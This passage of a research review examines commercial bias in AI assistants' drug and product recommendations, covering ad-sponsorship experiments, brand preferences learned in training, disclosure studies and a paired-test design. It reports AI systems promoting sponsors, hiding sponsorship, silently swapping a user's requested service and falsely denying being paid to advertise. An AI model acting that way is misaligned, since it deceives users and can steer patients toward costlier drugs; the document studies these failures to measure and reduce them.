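The researchers recorded promotion of payday lenders in all 200 trials on the OpenAI models and 958 of 1,000 on the others, an even worse result than in the original. However, they counted any answer containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning to stay away from payday loans counted as promotion. They read 30 random replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could be as high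 as about 10%. The models very probably promoted the lenders most of the time, but the exact rates are unreliable.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users could do to avoid sponsored recommendations. The best method was to ask the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. By comparison, an operator instruction to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

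The paper's title mainly credits the table, but the request also told the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, but no table, worked nearly as well, with a rate of 2.4% on the open-weight models. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser worked much less well, leaving the rate at 20.1%. A clear rule that left no room for favouring anyone may have helped most.

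Patients seldom have such a rule for choosing a drug. "The cheapest acceptable one" works well for choosing between a brand and a generic with the same ingredient, but badly for choosing between two different antidepressants, where the patient may not know which differences matter. The table's contents would also depend on the model, and a table of benefits could repeat the ad's claims. Asking for a table is easy and may help, but it protects only people who already suspect they need protection, and nobody seems to have tested it with drugs.

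### Other experiments

Several other studies have tested for commercial favouritism outside medicine. Wójcik and colleagues describe an audit in which seven models that write software systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes, without saying so, replaced a service the user had asked for. In another study, models ranked AI products connected to their own makers about 0.2 places higher than the products' test scores justified. Systems used in hiring also favoured options associated with their own provider. The commercial interest in these cases was the developer's own, so no paid advertising was needed. Wójcik and colleagues present these results as evidence that such favouritism is possible and measurable, but warn against assuming effects of the same size in health.

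*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes work by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents, which can buy things for the user, responded differently to a label marking a product as sponsored than to an endorsement from the shopping platform. "Advertising" may therefore be too broad a category for a single test.

The same paper raises the possibility that an agent could steer people by choosing which questions to ask, which most of these experiments would miss. A health assistant that asks whether someone would like a once-a-day tablet, but never asks what they can afford, has already favoured some drugs. Its answer might then follow sensibly from what the user said. The paper tests this only with artificial preferences and no human participants, but a paired test could cover it by comparing whole conversations.

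### From the tests to a health assistant

The third premise holds for most of the models tested, both when an ad is in the context and when the operator asks for favouritism. The size of the effect in a health assistant people actually use is much less certain. Wu and Maier and their colleagues used flights, study services and loans, and Omar and colleagues used one ad and one question in each conversation. A real user might ask follow-up questions that lead the assistant to reconsider the other drugs, or might see a new ad with each question.

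Consumer apps can also behave differently from the models inside them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared answers from the ChatGPT and Gemini apps with answers from the developer interfaces (APIs). They concluded that neither API answers nor any single answer could represent what consumers see, partly because the recommended products often changed when they repeated a question.

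They also found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. The drug experiment made every model pick one option, and the Gemini models' choices shifted the most. But if the Gemini app states a preference between drugs as rarely as it does between products such as phones, its users may see a weaker slant, perhaps in the order of a list.

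Omar and colleagues tested the versions available in February 2026. The companies have since released newer commercial models, and no retest on them seems to have appeared. The replication gives no reason to assume that newer models are better, though they may well be. Two of its most recent models, Qwen releases from February and April 2026, had the highest rates of sponsored recommendations, at 81% and 73%.

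The drug experiment also differs from how ChatGPT's ordinary ads are supposed to work, since OpenAI says the model doesn't receive them. It is closer to cases where a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, or where an outside service includes an ad in its results. There, an operator can't rely on a label to keep the ad from affecting the answer, because the ads in the experiment were labeled too.

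## Brand preferences that no current sponsor paid for

Shryock reports that in Omar and colleagues' experiment, the models chose the drug in question in 35% of responses even without an ad for it. Picking at random from the four drugs would have chosen it 25% of the time. Some of the difference may be medically justified, because the four drugs weren't always equally suitable, but some may come from earlier marketing. A model's training text includes company websites, news reports of drug launches and posts by patients who saw a drug on television, and much of that text uses brand names.

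An answer that repeats old marketing may leave a patient with an expensive tablet when a cheaper version of the same drug exists, even though nobody paid to affect the answer. It involves no conflict of interest unless the operator has a stake in which brand people buy. The distinction between repeated marketing and sponsorship matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because removing every ad from an assistant would not change brand preferences the model has already learned.

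Researchers can separate the causes of a brand preference by removing them one at a time. If the preference disappears when the ad or the operator's instruction is removed, sponsorship caused it. If it disappears when web search is turned off, it came from the retrieved pages. A preference that remains after both tests probably comes from training. Developer interfaces allow most of these tests, but consumer apps usually don't.

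Another method is to invent brands, which cannot have appeared in any model's training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment with four kinds of skincare product, in which familiar names such as CeraVe compete with nine fictional brands in each category. Only the name and a brief neutral description differ. As a preliminary check, the researchers asked three models to list their top five brands. The models named the familiar ones less often when asked in Chinese, and EltaMD, a sunscreen brand, appeared in at most 20% of those lists. The models may have been sensibly suggesting brands that Chinese speakers can buy, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that a model names whatever brands are common in text in the user's language.

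### The same ingredient under a famous name

A group led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University published the main study of this problem in medicines on 26 October 2026 in *Nature Health*. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash and the medical model MedGemma. According to Wanjek, they wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios covering 123 disease-drug combinations, and varied the patients' demographic and economic circumstances. Each scenario specified the active ingredient, and the model chose only which company's version to recommend. Medical benefit can therefore explain little of any brand preference, except where the versions differ in ways such as slow release.

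Each ingredient was available in an average of 5.5 approved products, yet a single product received 97.5% of first choices. The models chose original brands more often than generics, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work. Different models also largely made the same choices, so a patient who checked one company's assistant against another's would probably get the same product name from both.

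Nearly all first choices went to one product, so the patient's circumstances can hardly have mattered. Recommending the same brand to rich and poor patients is consistent, but the poor patients lose more. By contrast, models in the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues adjusted their recommendations a good deal to the user's apparent wealth. Those models were given the flight prices, whereas here the model may have had no reliable prices to work from.

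The favoured products tended to rank high in Google searches and to have their own Wikipedia pages. Marketing is only one possible reason for this correlation. An original brand is usually on the market for years before any generic arrives, so news reports, lawsuits and patients' stories use its name even if the company advertises little. The wording of the task may also have favoured brands. Many generics are sold under the name of the ingredient, and a model that is given that name and asked for a product may respond with a different name.

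Two other findings make it less likely that a current sponsor or good clinical judgement explains the brand preferences. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, reports that the models tended to neglect recently approved products and the ones doctors prescribe most. They also recommended some products that are no longer sold. Nobody pays to promote a discontinued drug, so those recommendations must come from old text.

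### How the choices compared with real prescriptions

The models' recommendations matched doctors' actual prescriptions in only 29.7% of answers, according to *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов*, from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. Random picks from five or six products would match roughly a fifth of the time, so the models did only somewhat better than chance, depending on how the researchers counted a match. The same report says the models chose an expensive option in 74.5% of cases, but it is unclear whether that means more expensive than the doctor's choice or the most expensive product available.

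When the researchers simulated replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices, the amount pharmacies paid for the drugs each year rose by $55.6 million. Wanjek describes this as about eleven times the original total, while Pace gives the increase as just over 1%. These figures cannot both be right. The discrepancy may come from an elevenfold increase being written as "1,100%", which an Italian reader would take to mean 1.1% because Italian uses a comma for the decimal point. This is a guess, but it favours the larger figure.

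If so, the original prescriptions in the simulation cost about $5 million, and the models' choices would have cost about $60 million. The ratio is more informative than the dollar amount, which depends on how many prescriptions the researchers included. Even the ratio is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that everyone follows the recommendation. A doctor may refuse, and pharmacists in many states can substitute the generic. The ratio is also based on acquisition costs, which don't include the rebates manufacturers give insurers on many brands.

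Asking for cheaper or generic products helped somewhat, but the recommendations stayed concentrated on a limited set, so even a user who asks about price won't see all the options. Many users won't know to ask, because a brand name doesn't show that the same drug is available under another name.

### Brands and apps in mental health advice

Real users rarely begin by naming the active ingredient. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to ordinary ones. The study presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models from eight developers and collected 35,055 free-text answers. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a relative, or a person described their own symptoms. Some questions were open-ended, asking what the model would recommend, and others asked whether it would recommend any medications, therapies,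 procedures or apps.

The researchers then searched for three drugs and their best-known brands. The table shows how often answers that named a drug used its brand name, alone or next to the generic name.

| Drug and brand | Clinician asking | Caregiver asking | Patient asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft), an antidepressant | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify), an antipsychotic | 13% | 31% | 37% |
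| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse), a stimulant | 67% | 85% | 85% |

A third of the answers to caregivers and patients that mentioned lisdexamfetamine used only the brand name. Flathers and colleagues conclude that, whatever the cause, the model becomes an "unwitting sales representative" for a manufacturer. They acknowledge that the models may be using plainer language with the public. Many Americans who have never heard of sertraline know what Zoloft is, so a good pharmacist might mention both names.

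Other results in the audit fit plain language better than salesmanship. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, so there is a good reason to mention it. When the question was open, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. A sales representative trying to create demand would hardly keep quiet in front of patients. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the clinician's version of a case always gave the diagnosis and the patient's often gave only symptoms.)

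Using only the brand name "Vyvanse" can still lead someone to ask a doctor for it by name, as the actors in the trial by Kravitz and colleagues did with Paxil. Giving the generic name first, with the brand in brackets, would be just as easy to understand and would tell the patient that there may be a choice.

The preference for well-known products was more striking with apps. When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two heavily funded meditation apps, in all 19 cases, and one of the two ranked first in seven. The researchers had included one case, a person grieving a spouse who had died three weeks earlier, as probably needing no treatment. For this person, Calm appeared in 84% of answers when the question asked about apps, but in only 1.1% when the question was open-ended.

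It is hard to say with confidence that this is a commercial bias. Headspace and Calm mostly came first for conditions that had no app of their own, where a general meditation app may be a reasonable suggestion. Products without a commercial owner also appeared fairly often, with resources from the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense in 11% of the answers about apps. But an equally good app from a smaller company would have had very little chance of being mentioned.

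Flathers and colleagues tested the models without system prompts or web search, so their findings reflect what the models learned in training. A consumer product that searches the web could name other brands, including ones whose makers have learned how to get their pages retrieved.

### Writing for models

Companies have long tried to improve their position in search results, and the equivalent for assistants is called generative engine optimisation. A company can publish pages that answer likely questions directly, fill them with figures and quotations that are easy to reuse, and try to get its product into the news articles and reviews that search software returns. Text published this year may also end up in the training data of later models. Unlike a paid place among an assistant's sources, this involves no payment to the operator, which may not know it is happening.

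Agencies that sell such services have an interest in showing that they work, so their figures on visibility or sales may be biased. Independent measurements are scarcer. In an experiment cited by Wójcik and colleagues, rewriting a page raised a source's visibility by up to about 40%, but the experiment did not measure how many companies do this.

In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI systems without making the choice materially harder for people. A seller may create one unintentionally by copying the style of a successful competitor. They looked for signs of mecha-nudges in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers.

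Their measure is how well a listing's text predicts a model's decision about it. GPT-5-mini marked each listing "select" or "pass", and the researchers balanced the sample so that the two were equally common. They then trained a second model to predict the decision, once with the listing's text and once without. The text's usable information is the difference in uncertainty between the two:

I(X → Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

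Here Z is the decision, X is the text and H is uncertainty measured in bits. Without the text, the prediction is a coin toss, so the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. Listings created before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 removed 0.645 bits of that. Later listings removed 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the 0.355 that remained. If the second model's predictions were all equally uncertain, this would correspond to an increase in accuracy from about 93% to 97%.

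A survey of human readers found no corresponding improvement. The later listings gave people 0.015 fewer bits of information, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). Having a model rewrite old listings added only 0.018 bits, so AI-written text does not seem to explain the change.

The term "nudge" implies more than the measurement shows. A listing can become more predictable because the model now reliably rejects it, and the word "junk" was among those that made decisions easier to predict. It is also puzzling that much of the increase came immediately after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could not yet read live listings and sellers had had little time to learn what it tended to choose. A second rise, after ChatGPT gained web search in late 2024, is easier to explain as adaptation. Frey and Ethayarajh make no causal claim, and their data are observational.

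They found no such change in drug labels, where the estimated shift was indistinguishable from zero. They had included the official labels on DailyMed, a US government website, as a comparison because companies must write them to a standard template and have little freedom to adapt them. This is mildly good news for health assistants, since it suggests that regulated text is less susceptible to the shift seen on Etsy. But it is not evidence about pages where drug companies have more freedom, such as product websites, patient stories and press releases. An operator that wanted a source less open to this kind of marketing could start with the labels, although a label describes one drug and does not compare it with others or give its price.

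### What this means for tests of sponsorship

An assistant may recommend a brand very often without any sponsorship, and it may have often recommended a sponsored brand before the sponsorship began. A single set of answers therefore can't show whether sponsorship affected the recommendations. A paired test can separate that effect from an existing tendency because it measures only how the recommendations change after an ad or instruction appears.

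The starting rate still limits how large an effect a paired test can measure. If a model already picks a product 97.5% of the time, an ad for that product can add at most 2.5 percentage points. An ad for an obscure generic could add far more. Researchers who tested only famous brands could therefore conclude that ads barely matter, simply because those brands had little room to rise. Wu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing the sponsoring airline at random, and a test with drugs could do the same with lesser-known manufacturers.

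The starting rate can also change over time. Flathers and colleagues cite research in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted even though its weights (the numbers set in training) and the prompt stayed the same. Researchers who tested an assistant before its operator introduced ads, and again six months later, might mistake such a shift for an effect of the ads. Testing the versions with and without ads in the same week would be safer.

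### An ideal adviser, a search page or a doctor

The main evidence in the assistants' favour is the small study by Tan and colleagues, which found that model answers about GLP-1 drugs were less commercially biased than web search. Wójcik and colleagues give a direct comparison like this more weight than several theoretical arguments that bias is possible. They found only one other study on the commercial side of consumer health answers, in which Falahee and colleagues recorded models repeatedly selecting a branded product but did not test why.

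Tan's and Ueda's results are compatible, because an answer can contain less sales talk than a page of search results and still name the most expensive version of a drug. The best-known GLP-1 drugs are also still under patent in the United States, so there is rarely a generic to name instead of the brand.

For someone deciding where to look something up, the fairest comparison for an AI assistant is a search page, because that is probably what they would use otherwise. It is a low standard, since search companies sell advertising on health searches. But bias is easier to notice on a search page, which shows competing links. A user might be better off with a search page that is more commercial but shows five sellers than with an assistant's less commercial answer that names one. Nobody seems to have tested which leads to better purchases.

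An ideal adviser would name the ingredient, explain that the approved versions are equivalent, and mention the price. The models in Ueda's study fell far short of this standard. Few human advisers always meet it either, so an assistant that falls short does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. It is still the right standard for a developer deciding what to fix. This case requires very little difficult medical judgement, and a current list of products and prices would supply most of what the models lacked.

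Doctors who have met sales representatives prescribe somewhat more of the promoted drug, yet their real prescriptions were cheaper than the models' choices in Ueda's simulation. Flathers and colleagues also cite an audit in which the care that models recommended cost about three times as much as the care the treating physicians chose. This is partly because insurers refuse to pay for some brands and pharmacists substitute generics, so patients often don't get the brand their doctor prefers. An assistant's answer has no such checks unless the patient then sees a doctor.

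Patients have to see a doctor to get prescription drugs, so the assistant adds to the doctor's influence instead of replacing it. A useful experiment would compare the prescriptions of patients who had consulted an assistant with those of similar patients who had not. The assistant and the doctor may well favor the same brand, because a company that promoted its brand heavily to doctors probably also made its name common in the text on which models train.

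## Disclosing sponsorship and testing for its effects

The fourth premise is that commercial influence on an assistant's answers is hard to see, so disclosure alone is not enough protection. An operator can disclose a conflict of interest, or someone can measure how the conflict affects the answers. Medicine has relied mostly on disclosure, with disappointing results.

### Advisers who admit a conflict

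In the best-known experiment on disclosure, students guessed the value of jars of coins (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). The students who guessed, called estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results for the 147 participants.

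In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
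| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the $4 rise in the advisers' suggestions. The estimators' errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

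Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may expect listeners to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate, or they may feel that misleading a listener is more acceptable after a warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes follow-up experiments on both. The evidence that advisers inflate their advice to compensate was mixed. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back because they feared that obvious exaggeration would backfire. The evidence that disclosure makes misleading advice feel more acceptable was strong, since people judged such advice less unethical when it came with a disclosure.

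The coin-jar result is weaker than its reputation suggests. With disclosure, the average guess was $18.14, almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice moved their average guess closer to the true value, although individual guesses became more scattered. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer.

A second experiment largely fixed this. 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which they judged more accurately, and each kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 when the conflict was undisclosed and $255,000 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice significantly, but they still earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

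People seem to discount conflicted advice too little partly because they can't tell how much the conflict has distorted it. Knowing the direction of the distortion may not help either. Cain and Moore gave 112 students a figure for the US population that was 50% too high or too low, then asked for their own estimates of this and similar quantities. Some students learned that whoever supplied the figures wanted them to guess too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the students' answers still followed the figures.

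Some experiments have had more encouraging results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory studies disagree, but argue that disclosure works best in those that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In medicine, a biased adviser is usually sincere. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. That could work where clients find out who advised them badly, but a patient who recovers after taking one of two equivalent tablets has no way of knowing whether the advice was bad.

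### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow advice, even though they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on this effect in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In one design, participants chose between two dice, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average as the other's. Advisers gained only if the participant chose the worse die. When advisers recommended that die, 52% of participants who did not know about the conflict followed the advice, compared with 81% of those who did know.

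Participants who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest said they trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it. Refusing would have denied the adviser a prize and implied that the adviser was corrupt. Sah and colleagues later found the same pattern outside the laboratory, when a man offered ferry passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. With no recommendation, 8% took the ticket. This rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it.

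In medicine, disclosing a bias can also make a doctor seem more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which an actor playing a surgeon described two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74% of the men chose it, compared with 65% when he did not. The admission increased their trust in the surgeon's expertise.

The pressure is much weaker in some situations. In the dice experiments, compliance fell from 84% to 52% when participants learned of the conflict from a third party instead of the adviser, and from 88% to 50% when they could change their minds after the adviser had left. A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that it worked only under four conditions, which patients rarely have all together: people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had a conflict, knew that the other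 had none, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

Most of this pressure should disappear with an assistant. Few people worry about insulting a chatbot or costing it a bonus. They read its answer in private, and anyone who needs a prescription has to wait for an appointment. The surgeon's result is more worrying, because an assistant could present sponsorship as a sign of quality. Readers are also likely to discount an assistant's sponsored advice too little, since this error depends on the reader and not on their relationship with the adviser.

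### What Open Payments changed

Open Payments was a much larger attempt to deal with conflicts of interest by telling the public about them, but few patients seem to have noticed. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues, 2017) reported the results of a national survey. Among patients whose doctors the researchers could identify, 65% had seen a doctor who had received a payment in the past year. Only 12% of respondents knew that the information was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received anything. In a study by Hwong, Sah and Lehmann, only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor's information on ProPublica, a news site that republished payment data.

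The effect on companies was also small. In *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (2021), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda followed payments for 16 diabetes brands to about 50,000 doctors, and estimated that disclosure reduced monthly payments by 2% on average. Payments rose significantly for 14% of drug-doctor pairs. The reduction was smaller for the doctors who had received the most money, though patients presumably had the most reason to ask about them.

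The effect of Open Payments on prescribing is harder to measure because the program covered the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Earlier state laws allow a better test, but the results are mixed. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda compared doctors on either side of the Massachusetts border and found that after the state passed a disclosure law, prescriptions fell in all three drug classes they studied. Massachusetts also restricted gifts at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole drop. In *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing*, Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found little or no effect in Maine and West Virginia.

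Open Payments was meant as a warning, but it has arguably been more useful to researchers than to patients. Most of the studies linking payments to prescribing depend on it. AI assistants have no equivalent public record of which advertisers paid an operator, how much they paid or which health questions their ads accompanied.

### Whether users notice the ads

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later presented as *Ads That Talk Back*, tested whether people notice ads included in a chatbot's answers. In the study, 179 people used a purpose-built chatbot resembling ChatGPT for tasks such as planning meals, believing that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One version had no ads, another mentioned products in its answers, and a third did the same but added a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of those answers.

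In the versions with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, depending on the group, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Of the 58 people who used the version with the link, only about half noticed it. At most four clicked on it, which was the only way to see the list of promoted products. (The researchers give the number of clicks as two, three and four in different places.)

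People who saw ads written by the better of the two models, without the link, rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than people who saw no ads. Those who used the version with the link trusted the chatbot less. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the comparisons are rough, and both models are now old. A small link in a corner is also easy to miss, so the study is better evidence against that design than against labels in general.

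### Labels compared with fuller warnings

Two experiments from 2026 used labels that were much harder to miss. In one, the book-shopping study by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted it without disclosure. Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those, and 55.5% of that group still picked a sponsored book.

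The difference of 5.7 points could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so the study does not show that labels are useless. The researchers also tested the two groups about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than if they had recruited both groups together. But if the labels had protected people well, far fewer than half of the second group should have chosen a sponsored book.

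The transcripts suggest that the labels did so little because they didn't address how the chatbots described the other books. The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of a sponsored choice was how many caveats and warnings they added about the others. The next best was how flatly they described those others. A health assistant could likewise label a sponsor's tablet correctly and then dwell on the side effects of its rivals. In some of the book conversations, the chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant.

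Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) got a better result from a fuller disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

| What people saw | Shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
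|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone in the second group remembered the label, but it gave them no new information, because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. People in the third group learned the chatbot's goal and were persuaded about half as much. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

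This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect people who use AI, but it is an unusually favourable case because the third group read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Cain and Banker's objection applies here, because an operator is unlikely to disclose that it told its assistant to promote a drug and keep quiet about it. A plausible commercial disclosure would be closer to "this company pays us, and we asked the assistant to mention its product first". Nobody seems to have tested that kind of disclosure on health questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

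The fourth premise therefore holds for ordinary labels, which many people miss and which may change few decisions even when seen. It is less certain for a disclosure that spells out the operator's instructions, though half of the persuasive effect remained even then. Fuller disclosure could still help indirectly, because an operator that had to publish its instructions might choose more innocent ones. Loewenstein and colleagues note that where public disclosure has worked, in areas such as health and safety warnings, it usually changed the behaviour of the organisations disclosing more than that of readers.

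### When the model leaves out the sponsor

An operator that relies on the model to mention a sponsor may get no disclosure. In flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, models sometimes brought up a sponsored flight when the user had asked for a different one, and on average 65% of those answers did not mention the sponsorship. The omission rate was about 98% for Claude Opus 4.5, 89% for GPT-5.1, 70% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

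This order is surprising because Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that favoured sponsors least and Grok 4.1 Fast was among those that favoured them most. A model's openness about sponsorship is evidently a poor guide to how much it favours sponsors, so a company would have to test the two separately. Wu and colleagues call the omission "concealment", but a model may also not mention a sponsor because the user didn't ask about one.

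An operator can avoid the problem by having ordinary software add the label. This is harder when an outside service puts the ad into the model's context. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 42.2% of the ads in results from such services had none of the five kinds of disclosure they looked for, such as the advertiser's name or a statement of the commercial relationship. They propose that services attach a standard record to each ad, listing its sponsor, the reason for showing it and where its link leads. The assistant's interface could then display the record regardless of what the model wrote. The scheme relies on services to declare their ads honestly, although an operator could check some declarations against the affiliate codes in the links.

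Even a perfect label would show only that someone had paid. Most users would also want to know whether the payment changed the answer, and a model may be unable to tell them. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to promote products. One participant asked it whether it was being paid to advertise, and complained that it said no. A truthful model could have disclosed the instructions, but it would still have had trouble saying how they changed its answers.

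To know whether an ad influenced an answer, we would have to compare that answer with the one the model would have written without the ad. In the drug experiment by Omar and colleagues, models that had received the ad chose the advertised drug in about 48 of every 100 answers. On balance, about 13 of those 48 answers were due to the ad, but nothing in the answers distinguishes the 13 from the other 35. If a model adds that the ad did not affect its recommendation, that statement is a guess. An operator could honestly publish the average effect instead, for example that an ad for a drug raises the drug's share of recommendations by 13 percentage points, but it would have to measure the effect first.

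### A paired test for drug recommendations

For drug recommendations, a paired test could work as follows:

1. Write cases in which several treatments suit the patient equally well, and have independent clinicians confirm this before anyone sees the results.
2. For each case, pick the advertised drug at random from the suitable options.
3. Ask each question with the ad and without it, and change nothing else.
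4. Repeat both versions many times in new conversations, in random order and within a few days.
5. Have people or software score the answers without knowing which ones had an ad.
6. For each case, subtract the drug's share of recommendations without the ad from its share with the ad, then average the differences across cases.
7. Compare the links, buttons and default choices as well as the text.

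Suppose an assistant recommends a certain antihistamine in 6 of 20 answers without an ad and 10 of 20 with one. That is a shift from 30% to 50%, or 20 percentage points. Another case might show no shift, or a small one in the other direction. The main result is the average shift across all cases. The options in each case need to be equally good medically, because otherwise a critic could argue that the ad had merely made the model more likely to name the best drug.

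Choosing the advertised drug at random prevents an assistant's existing preference for famous brands from being mistaken for an effect of the ad. If each case has four options and the ad has no effect, the assistant will recommend the advertised drug 25% of the time on average, even if it always recommends the same brand. The version without the ad is still worth running because it shows which drugs the assistant recommends less often when it recommends the advertised one more. A third version could replace the ad with a neutral paragraph about the drug, to test whether the assistant responds to advertising in particular or to any mention of a drug.

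The scoring should cover more than which drug the assistant names first. Caveats about rivals mattered most in the book study, so scorers should count the warnings and words each option receives and note which options the assistant drops. Scoring software must not receive the ad or the model's private reasoning, which misled the judge in the replication by Maier and colleagues.

To cover the pathway traces that Wójcik and colleagues describe, testers would record which options have a button, where each button leads and how many steps the other options take. Many ad links hide their destination, so testers may have to follow them. This needs some care, because a click can cost an advertiser money or earn someone a commission. Pouryousef and colleagues opened none of the ad links in their study.

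### How many answers a test needs

A small effect takes far more answers to detect than a large one. For a simple comparison of two percentages, the number of independent answers needed in each arm, with and without the ad, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the drug's share of recommendations without the ad and p₂ is its share with the ad. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size.

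For the rise that Omar and colleagues found, from 35% to 47.6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.477 / 0.0159, or about 236 answers in each arm. Detecting a rise from 35% to 37% requires 7.84 × 0.461 / 0.0004, or about 9,030 in each arm, which is about 38 times as many answers for an effect about one-sixth the size. A two-point rise is still worth detecting in a popular assistant, since it would change 20,000 of every million recommendations.

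The formula assumes independent answers, but repeated answers to one case are not independent because they share whatever is unusual about that case.

What limits the precision is how much the shift varies between cases. Call its standard deviation s and the number of cases k. However many times a tester repeats each question, the standard error of the average shift cannot fall below

s / √k

Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 25 points across cases, an invented figure but a plausible one, since some cases in the drug experiment reversed completely. With 33 cases, the standard error is at least 4.4 points, so the margin of error is about plus or minus nine points. A test of that size would clearly detect an average shift of 12.6 points, but it could not reliably detect a shift of two points, even with a million answers from the same cases. Detecting a two-point shift with 80% power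 would take about 1,225 different cases. A tester with a limited budget should therefore repeat each case only enough to get a reasonably stable percentage, then spend the rest on new cases.

The analysis also has to group answers by case. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did something similar for their 60 policy issues, with a statistical model that gave each issue its own starting level. A drug test would also need to let the size of the shift vary between cases. Otherwise, the analysis would treat 1,000 answers about one patient as if they were about 1,000 patients, and the margin of error would be far too narrow.

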